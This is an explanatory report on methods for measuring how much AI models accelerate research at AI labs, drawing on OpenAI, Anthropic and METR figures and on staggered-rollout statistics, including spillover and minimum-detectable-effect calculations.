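Suppose late teams get a new model six weeks after early teams. A typical idea takes two weeks to design and four weeks to test on a small scale, then waits eight weeks for the next large training run. An idea that began with the new model therefore can't reach a large training run before week 14. Every gain the lab adopts during the six-week gap comes from earlier work, so the estimated effect on adopted gains will be close to zero no matter how good the model is.

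Token use and merged code would readily change within those six weeks, so a lab that wants a clear result from a short delay is likely to choose an outcome that is a poor measure of progress. A longer delay would help, but the late teams would go without whatever benefit the model provides for each extra week.

One compromise is to mark every project that starts during the gap and follow it to the end. By week 14, the late teams will have had the new model for eight weeks, so the comparison measures the effect of a six-week head start, which is smaller than the effect of having the model throughout. Another compromise is to blindly rate intermediate products such as experiment plans or write-ups of small tests, since those appear within weeks.

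A lab can also check its fast measures against earlier releases. If the teams whose experiment counts rose most after the last two models also had more gains adopted six months later, the lab can put more trust in the count. That relationship may not hold for the next model, especially if the model makes weak experiments take almost no effort to run.

Measuring all six outcomes is sensible, but the lab should name the main one before the rollout. If the model has no effect and the six measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant gain or loss at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

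### OpenAI's figures

The record number of experiments per researcher that OpenAI reported in September 2026 is consistent with AI speeding up research, but it doesn't measure by how much. OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. If each researcher's share of that power had grown by 50%, researchers could have run 50% more experiments without any help from AI. The record also came in a summer when OpenAI paused some training of its latest models. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. A count of experiments doesn't separate these tests from experiments meant to improve a model's capabilities.

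OpenAI's November report gives a more direct measure of research work, the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are before-and-after figures for the whole research organisation, so there is no group that received the models later whose change could be subtracted.

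Doubling an agent's success rate does not necessarily double a researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. A researcher gives it to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent failed.

at 23% success: 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours

at 46% success: 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours

incremental uplift: 2.81 ÷ 2.12 ≈ 1.33

If checking takes an hour and a half, the task takes 3.81 hours with the older agent and 3.12 hours with the newer one. The newer agent is still 1.22 times as fast as the older one, but both are slower than doing the task by hand. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so checking time matters at OpenAI.

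OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. With an even split, the overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers then delegated three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 65.5% with the same agents. The rate could also fall if people hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. A study can correct for these shifts by weighting each kind of task by its share before the new model arrived.

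In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmark trends. This is a good reason for a lab to use its own tasks instead of a public test. But if researchers were delegating harder tasks by October, their choices would explain part of the slow growth, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell how much.

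OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. There were 101 respondents, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If output were proportional to headcount, a team that would accept losing 40% of its people must believe that agents multiply its output by at least 1/0.6, or 1.67. The same assumption about computing power would give 1/0.7, or 1.43. If output grew only with the square root of headcount, the first figure would fall to 1.29. Asking about losing the agents gets closer to measuring total uplift than comparing two models does, but the question was hypothetical.

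In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model over help from a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This shows strong agreement about which is better, but not how much better. The poll would look the same whether the newest model was slightly more useful or ten times as useful.

For the final product, ixbt.com reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio of these rates is about 1.17, but it is a poor estimate of how much OpenAI has accelerated because it compares one company's internal figures with a public trend over a different but overlapping period.

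### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has since studied another lab much more closely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff over 11 weeks. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

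Benchmark progress is further downstream than the last row of the table of outcomes, because it reflects the combined effect of all adopted gains. But a lab has only one such number, so METR had to compare Anthropic with its own past, which leaves other explanations for faster progress to rule out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but new techniques are harder to exclude. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A technique like that can speed up benchmark progress even if people did all the research behind it.

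METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate of AI's share as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If the earlier rate is 1 and the current rate 1.9, the increase is 0.9 and AI's part of it is 0.72. Without that part the rate would be 1.18, so

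AI's effect on the rate: 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

If the share is still 80%, the ends of the interval give an effect between about 1.4 and 2.1. This is not AI's total effect on Anthropic's progress, because its researchers were already using AI during the earlier period. It is also an effect on the lab's speed, which can differ greatly from the effect on one team's speed.

The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it covers newer models that Anthropic had not released. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists errors that could make the estimate too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually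 slow, both of which would make the acceleration look too large. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will consider the threshold met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 extends both below and above 2, so the benchmark result alone can't show whether the threshold has been met.

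Outsiders cannot check much of the rest because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help others go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks in a statement on 5 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

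METR did see some data by team. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a summary that lists internal surveys of self-reported uplift by team, lines of code and pull requests for the company and some research teams, and records that attribute progress to particular staff. The summary doesn't mention when each team received each model. With those dates, an analyst could have run the calculations for a staggered rollout on the code and survey data, though both are weak outcome measures. The attribution records might have been more valuable, since they could connect a team's early access to gains that Anthropic later used.

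OpenAI's September report doesn't include a comparison between teams that got a model early and teams that got it late, and neither do the headline findings of its November report or of METR's assessment. In October 2026, METR listed the questions it thinks the public needs answered about the acceleration of AI research, and those questions guided its conclusions about Anthropic. The first conclusion is about the pace of the whole company's progress, which a comparison between teams can't measure directly.

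### What staff say about their own speed

Self-reports give the largest estimates of productivity gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

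Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average, which is larger than the effect most comparisons of successive models are designed to detect.

The wording of a poll matters as well. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question behind an earlier survey, in which staff reported a fourfold gain, and to say how long people had spent answering. A question like "How much faster do you work?" could refer to typing code, finishing a project or improving the company's models, and the true answers could easily be 12 times, 2 times and 1.1 times respectively.

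The 12-fold figure was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If staff exaggerated equally both times, the exaggeration would cancel and leave an incremental uplift of 2, but people may exaggerate more about the newest model. Suppose staff overstate their speed by a factor of 1.5 with the old model and 1.8 with the new one, and the new model really makes them 1.1 times as fast as the old one did.

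reported incremental uplift: 1.1 × 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.32

Difference-in-differences doesn't remove this error. The late teams still have the old model and keep exaggerating by 1.5, so the subtraction leaves the extra exaggeration from the early teams' enthusiasm in the estimate. A lab could try to hide which model people are using, but heavy users would probably notice within a day.

Surveys can be improved. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended different framing, a larger sample and finer answer options. It would also help to ask about one task from the past week, including how long it took and what the person would have done without the new model, because people can check those answers against logs. Surveys are most useful for facts that no log contains, such as which tasks people postponed or why they gave up on an agent's work.

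### The smallest effect a lab can detect

Even a good outcome is useless if it varies so much that the effect disappears in the noise. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For difference-in-differences with two groups of teams, it is approximately

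minimum detectable effect in logs = 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of early and late teams, and s is the standard deviation across teams of the change in log output. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of success. With 20 teams, half of them early, and s = 0.30:

2.8 × 0.30 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.376

e^0.376 ≈ 1.46

The lab can reliably detect a gain only if the new model raises output by at least about 46%. The table shows this minimum for other designs.

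| Early teams | Late teams | Standard deviation of log change | Minimum detectable gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.15 | 21% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.30 | 18% |
| 155 | 155 | 0.30 | 10% |

Few labs could divide their researchers into 310 teams doing comparable work, so most won't be able to detect a 10% gain from a minor update.

A standard deviation of 0.30 is, if anything, optimistic. If a team completes about 20 experiments a month and the number varies only by chance, the month-to-month change in its log has a standard deviation of about √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32. Holidays, deadlines and broken clusters add more variation.

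The easiest way to reduce the noise is to use records from before the rollout. Using three months of earlier data instead of one lowers the standard deviation from chance alone to √(1/60 + 1/20), or 0.26, and lowers the minimum detectable gain with 20 teams from about 49% to 38%. Three months of data on each side of the access date would lower that gain to 26%, but the late teams would have to wait three months for access.

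Effects on slow outcomes are much harder to detect. Suppose each of the 20 teams contributes one gain to a training run per quarter, and the lab compares one quarter before access with one quarter after. Each group then has about ten adopted gains per quarter. The standard error of the log estimate is roughly √(4/10), or 0.63, so the minimum detectable effect is a factor of e^(2.8 × 0.63), or almost 6. The approximation is crude with counts this small, but it implies that the study would miss even a doubling about four times in five. The lab would need a long gap for the outcome to respond, as well as many more teams to detect the change.

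### Results that are too large when they appear

A study that is too small also tends to overstate the gains it detects. Suppose the true gain is 18%, as in the first invented example. With 20 teams and a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.134 in logs, and the study would find a statistically significant gain only about 23% of the time. A significant estimate would have to exceed 1.96 × 0.134, or 0.263, which is a gain of 30%. Every significant gain from this study would therefore overstate the true gain by at least 12 percentage points.

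If a lab publishes only its significant results, readers will see a series of large gains, and multiplying them together will give a total that is much too high. A lab should publish every comparison it runs, with its interval. In this study, an estimated gain of 10% would have an interval from a loss of about 15% to a gain of about 43%. The model could be useless or excellent, so it would be wrong to report the result as "no effect".

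Averaging results across several releases improves precision. If the same 20 teams take part in five staggered rollouts and the random errors are independent, the estimated average gain per release is as precise as one from a single study of 100 teams. The lab could then detect an average gain of 18%, although it still couldn't tell which of the five models was responsible. If the same keen teams go first every time, adding more releases won't remove the bias this causes.

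### Inference with few teams

The number that matters for all these calculations is the number of teams, because the lab gives access to teams. It is tempting to count people instead. Suppose 20 teams have ten researchers each, and the correlation between the changes of two people on the same team is 0.3, since they share projects, deadlines and computing power. The 200 researchers then carry as much information as

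200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

independent people. An analyst who treats them as 200 will report a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.9, and will find a "significant" effect of a useless model about 31% of the time instead of 5%. Treating each week as a separate observation causes the same trouble, because a team that is having a good week is likely to have another. The simplest protection is to reduce each team to one number, its change in log output, and compare those numbers.

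With few teams, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because the analyst must estimate the standard deviation from those teams. For 20 teams, the correct multiplier is 2.10, which raises the minimum detectable gain from 46% to about 49%. For six teams, the correct multiplier is 2.78.

A permutation test doesn't need a formula for the standard error. The analyst relabels the teams as early or late in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. With three early and three late teams, there are only 20 relabellings. Even if every early team improved more than every late team, 2 of the 20 would give a difference at least that large in either direction, so the p-value can't be lower than 10%. Twenty teams split evenly allow 184,756 relabellings, which is plenty. The test treats all relabellings as equally likely, which is false if a manager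 picked the early teams because their work suited the model.

Looking at each team separately is just as useful when there are so few. Suppose ten early teams show an average gain of 0.12 in logs over the late teams, or about 13%. If one team gained 0.90 and the other nine averaged 0.03, the model may have transformed one team's work and done little for the rest, or that team may have hired three people in the same month. Recalculating the result with each team left out in turn would show that the average depends on one team, and the reason for that team's gain would probably be easier to find in its own records than with any test.

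## When one team's access changes another team's work

A team's gain may also come from another team's access to the new model. Every calculation so far has assumed that a team's output depends only on whether that team has the model, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. With 20 teams, each with or without the model, there are 2²⁰ possible arrangements, a little over a million, and in principle a team's output could be different under each. Under the assumption, each team has only two possible outputs, one with the model and one without it.

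The assumption that one team's access doesn't affect another team's work fails in a lab because teams share code, computing power and staff. A team with early access might use the new model to write a faster data loader that every team then runs. It might also run more experiments and leave fewer GPUs for everyone else. Running the model takes computing power too, and hardware can't run experiments while it is serving the model. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of this computing power a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

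Early teams can also take up other people's time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. If people on late teams review early teams' code, early access slows the late teams down.

One team's access can also save other teams time. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main internal channels for technical support. If a team that answers such questions has to wait for a new model, it may still get more done because the teams with early access ask it fewer questions. Comparing the waiting team with the early teams would then understate the model's effect.

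### Two errors in opposite directions

Suppose early teams gain 20% from a new model and build better tools with it. Late teams use the same tools and gain 8%. The study divides one by the other:

1.20 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.11

It reports a gain of 11%, which is too low. Now suppose the early teams again gain 20%, but partly by taking computing power from the late teams, whose output falls by 10%:

1.20 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.33

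This time the study reports 33%, which is too high. The table shows what happened to the whole lab if each group makes up half of it.

| Spillover | Early teams | Late teams | Study reports | Whole lab gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared tools | +20% | +8% | +11% | +14% |
| Lost computing power | +20% | −10% | +33% | +5% |

The last column still doesn't show what would happen if every team had the model. In the second case, the early teams could no longer take computing power from teams without the model. To estimate the result, we need an assumption about how computing power affects output. Suppose a team's output is the square root of the product of its working speed and its computing power. If the late teams' output fell to 0.90, their computing power fell to 0.81 and the early teams' computing power rose to 1.19.

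early teams' working speed: 1.20² ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.21

output if every team has the model: √1.21 = 1.10

Giving the model to everyone would therefore raise output by 10%, twice what the lab gained during the rollout and less than a third of what the study reported.

If the shared tools help both groups equally, the 11% is what a late team would gain from access now that the tools exist. A lab needs that number to decide whether to end the delay, but the 11% understates how much the model has helped the lab overall.

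Both kinds of spillover can happen in the same rollout. If late teams gain 8% from tools and lose 10% for lack of computing power, their output is 1.08 × 0.90, or 0.972 of its old level. An analyst who sees so small a change might conclude that there was no spillover. The loss of computing power may also start on the first day, while useful tools take weeks to build. The estimated gain from the model would then start at 1.20 ÷ 0.90, or 33% and fall to 1.20 ÷ 0.972, or about 23%. The model's benefit would seem to shrink, although the early teams' gain stayed at 20%.

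### How quickly computing power moves

OpenAI has published a record of computing power moving between projects. On 7 August 2026, it required Astra to run in higher-security research environments because preliminary evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that, over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, leaving the total largely unchanged.

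These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs beforehand and that the total fell by roughly 2%. Suppose an analyst had treated the other projects as an unaffected comparison group:

(1 − 0.592) ÷ (1 + 0.172) ≈ 0.35

This would suggest that the restrictions cut the allocation by 65%, but Astra's own share of the work lost 59% and the lab as a whole lost almost nothing.

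The restrictions limited work on Astra, such as training it and running experiments on it. They did not give some researchers Astra's help and withhold it from others, so the figures are evidence of substitution, not uplift. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, which also fits its researchers' reports. The starting point was also unusual because most of Astra's allocation in the previous weeks had gone to testing safety and security improvements.

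Progress can also slow while the total stays steady. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. The GPUs were put to other uses within a week, but those uses may have been worth much less.

### Designs that limit spillover

A lab can give access to groups of teams that share code instead of to single teams. The tools that an early team builds then mostly reach teams that also have the model. The lab should form the groups before the rollout, using records of which teams edit each other's files and review each other's work.

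Grouping teams leaves fewer units to compare. The table uses the earlier example of a lab with 20 teams, where the standard deviation of the change in log output is 0.30. The assumed correlation between the changes of two teams in the same group is 0.3, and the calculations include the extra uncertainty in small samples.

| What the lab compares | Early and late units | Minimum detectable gain |
|---|---:|---:|
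| Single teams | 10 and 10 | 49% |
| Pairs of teams that share code | 5 and 5 | 63% |
| Divisions of five teams | 2 and 2 | About 200% |

Comparing whole divisions limits spillover the most but is the least precise design, since the new model would have to triple output for the study to detect the effect reliably. A permutation test doesn't solve this, because there are only six ways to label two of four divisions as early, so the p-value can't be lower than 33%. With only one early division and one late one, the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of any other event that affected only one of them.

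A less demanding option is to keep treating each team as a separate unit but drop the late teams that share the most code with early ones. If this removes 5 of the 10 late teams, the minimum detectable gain rises to about 65%. Comparing the estimates with and without those five also hints at the direction of the spillover. If the estimate rises without them, they were probably benefiting from the early teams' tools. But late teams that share no code with early ones may do very different work, which makes the parallel trends assumption harder to defend.

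None of this helps with a computing cluster that the whole lab shares. The lab should therefore record each team's computing power as an outcome, along with how long its jobs wait in the queue. In the earlier example, the lab would have seen in its logs that the early teams' share of the cluster rose from 50% to almost 60%.

Keeping these records doesn't reduce the number of teams in the study, but it takes a lot of data to show that the model caused the shift. If computing power varies twice as much between teams as output does, a study of 20 teams could reliably detect only a relative increase of about 120% or more. The increase in the example is 47% (1.19 ÷ 0.81 = 1.47). Comparing only early and late teams that used the same amount of computing power wouldn't solve the problem, because the model affected how much the early teams used. Freezing every team's allocation during the study would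 be better. This also keeps every team in the study, but the result then applies to a lab that can't move computing power to where it is most useful.

To measure spillover directly, a lab can vary the share of teams with access across groups. For example, it could divide 20 teams into four groups of five, then give the model early to one team in each of two groups and to four teams in each of the other two. The analyst then compares the teams still waiting in the first two groups with those still waiting in the other two. Any difference not explained by chance or by existing differences between the groups is spillover.

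This comparison uses only the waiting teams, eight in the first two groups and two in the others. It would usually detect spillover only if the spillover more than doubled the waiting teams' output or cut it by more than half. Reliably finding a difference of 8% would take almost 240 waiting teams of each kind, even if no two of them shared a deadline or a manager. A single lab can therefore use this design to rule out very large spillovers but not to measure ordinary ones.

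### From a faster team to a faster lab

Even an estimate free of spillover describes how fast teams work, and the company's models may improve at a different pace. Suppose a new model makes researchers three times as fast at half of their work and does nothing for the other half. If they have to do the two halves in sequence, the overall gain is

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 3) = 1.5

If the first half took no time, the gain would still be only a factor of 2. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much faster a computer program could run when only part of it could be sped up. Anthropic cites the same law to explain its shortage of code review. In the example, the unchanged half of the work now takes 75% of researchers' time, so the next model will help little unless it speeds up that half.

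OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. Its agents are already much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. According to OpenAI's November report, they succeed in launching runs on their own only 35% of the time. High-level planning makes up a very small part of what the agents write.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether such bottlenecks are slowing a lab down. According to thezvi, METR concluded in its assessment of Anthropic that there were no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

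Computing power limits the gain further, because researchers who have ideas 1.5 times as fast still need hardware to test them. In a reply to Anthropic on the blog of Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt proposes this formula for the pace of research:

pace of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If both inputs double, the pace doubles. With computing power fixed, researchers who are 1.5 times as fast raise the pace by a factor of 1.5^0.55, or 1.25. Greenblatt also attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to research on algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up:

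⅔ × 1.25 + ⅓ ≈ 1.17

A model that triples the speed of half the work would therefore speed up the lab's overall progress by 17%.

What a study measures determines where its estimate enters this calculation. Time to finish a coding task measures how fast people work, so it belongs at the start. The number of useful findings a team produces with a fixed amount of computing power already reflects the shortage of hardware. If that number rises by 25%, applying the exponent would count the shortage twice and reduce the gain to 13%.

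### How much uplift would double progress

In 2026, Anthropic, Greenblatt and Thomas Kwa of METR gave very different answers to the question of how much the gains staff get from AI speed up overall progress. Anthropic judged that the fourfold gain its staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview, relative to no AI, multiplied its overall progress by less than 2. It thought a doubling would take about a 40-fold gain, mainly because testing promising ideas at scale takes computing power.

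Anthropic also looked into early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than people first thought, or different. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is useful evidence of how a large gain on a task can lead to a smaller gain in progress toward a better model, though Anthropic concedes that following up only positive claims introduces some selection bias.

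Under Redwood Research's formula, a fourfold uplift also falls short of doubling overall progress. It multiplies the pace of research by about 2.15 and overall progress by about 1.75. But the uplift needed to double progress is lower on Greenblatt's figures, at about 5.3 times researchers' current speed. He is unsure of the exponents and calls 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for researchers' speed. The table shows how much the results depend on them.

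| Exponent on researchers' speed | Overall progress with a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's figure of 40 requires an exponent of about 0.25, just below his range. Greenblatt says another public model, from the AI Futures Project, implies a requirement of about 8. Anthropic's estimate could still be right, but Kwa notes that its method isn't public, so nobody outside the company can check which assumption accounts for the difference.

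OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would trade for coding agents offers a rough check on the exponent. If the two median answers, 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power, would hurt a team equally, and the two exponents add up to 1, then

0.60^a = 0.70^(1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.41

With that exponent, doubling overall progress would require an uplift of about 9. This is weak evidence, partly because the survey asked about losing people rather than about people working more slowly.

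Redwood Research distinguishes serial uplift, which is as good as having every employee work X times as fast without AI, from parallel uplift, which is as good as having X times as many employees. It regards parallel uplift as much less useful. Ten times as many researchers would duplicate some of each other's work, and they would still have to wait for each experiment before planning the next. A third measure, uplift on new tasks, is how much slower last week's work would have been without AI. Cadillac tasks can inflate it. Anthropic didn't say in its system card which of these measures its staff had in mind when they answered 4.

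Greenblatt thought serial uplift at Anthropic was probably closer to 1.55, with low confidence. Under his formula, that makes overall progress about 1.18 times as fast. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR later judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Either AI was helping researchers more than he thought, or researchers' speed affects overall progress more than his exponent implies, or something other than AI contributed.

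The two sides also disagree about timing. Anthropic argued that any acceleration up to the release of Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so it didn't implicate Mythos Preview. Greenblatt drew the opposite conclusion, replying that if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. Anthropic is right that a model can't have helped to build itself before it existed, but Greenblatt's inference is more relevant to deciding how cautious to be about the next model.

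### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa avoids the survey and starts from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code. In his simplest model,

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. He sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and assumes that AI gives no help with other work. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83.

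Kwa tests how the uplift changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are strong complements, researchers will use the time they save on code to do other things. For code to have risen eightfold, AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast while coding's share of researchers' time fell to 17%, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If they are close substitutes, researchers would spend 95% of their time on code, AI would make coding only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift would be 3.07. The uplift hardly changes because the amount of code reflects both how fast people write it and how much time they spend on it.

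The value of β matters much more. Kwa keeps it at 0.5 and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. His simplest model gives an uplift of 1.87 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time on code, and 4.29 if they used to spend 70%. The uplift is above 2 only if that share was more than a third, since 8^(1/3) is 2.

Wordy code makes the condition stricter. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' completed changes contained about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and the coding share has to be above 47% for the uplift to exceed 2. Kwa also has a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code. In that version, correcting for wordiness lowers the uplift from 2.33–2.66 to 1.84–2.08.

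The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. But they may write more code than is optimal because working with agents is fun or because their company tracks how much they write. Kwa accounts for these problems and settles on a central estimate of about 2.5. That estimate seems possible, but it rests on one measure of output and on a coding share that nobody outside Anthropic has measured.

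Kwa uses Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 to convert researchers' uplift into the lab's research speed. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. With the same exponent, Redwood Research finds that doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3, because it also counts the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. With that third included, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress only 1.51 times as fast.

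| Estimate | Current uplift | Uplift needed for a doubling | What doubles |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | About 4, from a survey | About 40 | Overall progress |
| Redwood Research | About 1.55 | About 5.3 | Overall progress |
| Kwa | About 2.5 | About 3.5 | Research, without larger training runs |

All three estimates give AI's effect with computing power held fixed, but labs keep buying more computing power. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which would multiply the pace of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year even if uplift stayed the same. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be about 5.1 times as fast, but AI's direct contribution would account for only a doubling.

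Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that these two kinds of growth are linked, because a company has a strong incentive to buy its researchers more computing power when AI makes them faster. He applies Redwood Research's formula to METR's assessment of Anthropic and finds that accounting for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than 50%.

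Any such share depends on how one divides the credit. Suppose researchers' speed and computing power both double, so the pace of research doubles too. Without the faster researchers, the pace would have risen to 2^0.45, or 1.37, times its original level, so they account for 63% of the increase. Without the extra computing power, it would have risen to 2^0.55, or 1.46, times its original level, so the computing power accounts for 54%. The shares add up to 117% because each input makes the other more useful. If the company bought the hardware only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole increase.

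Comparing early and late teams can't settle this, because difference-in-differences removes the gain from any extra hardware that the lab shares equally among its teams.

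## Results from staggered rollouts outside AI labs

Employers other than AI labs have also given AI tools to some workers before others, and a few have let researchers analyse the records. Most of these studies compare workers who have a tool with workers who don't, so their estimates are closer to total uplift than to incremental uplift. The studies also show how much an estimate from real data can depend on the comparison group and the length of the study.

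### Customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 technical-support chat agents for a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore.

Agents needed a three-hour training session before they could use the tool. Only two employees of the supplier taught these sessions, and both had other full-time duties. The company's budget also capped the number of users. Within those limits, managers at each office decided when each agent would be trained, and they sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. The share of the average team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. The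 shortage of trainers was unrelated to any agent's performance, but the order in which managers chose agents may have been related to it.

The main outcome was the number of customer issues an agent resolved per hour. Agents who eventually got the tool resolved about 2.0 an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on which agents are compared.

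| Comparison | Gain in issues resolved per hour |
|---|---:|
| Agents with the tool (2.5) and agents who never got it (1.7) | 47% |
| Agents with the tool (2.5) and future users before they got it (1.97) | 27% |
| Regression that adjusts for month and location | 23.9% |
| Regression that also adjusts for each agent's usual output and length of service | 15.2% |

The apparent gain shrinks by about two-thirds from the first row to the last. Newer methods for staggered access gave results similar to the usual regression, probably because the effect changed little over time. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady.

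The main doubt about the 15.2% estimate is that managers may have given the tool first to agents who were about to improve anyway, which would make the estimate too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by replacing each agent's own access date with the date when anyone on the agent's team first got access, which depends less on a manager's opinion of that agent. The estimate rose from 0.30 extra issues an hour (15.2%) to 0.55 (about 28%). So the managers' choices don't seem to have inflated the main result, but two reasonable analyses of the same rollout gave very different estimates.

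Individual results also differed widely from the average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained little speed and lost a little quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found changes in response time ranging from a 13% cut to a 9% rise across five groups of agents.

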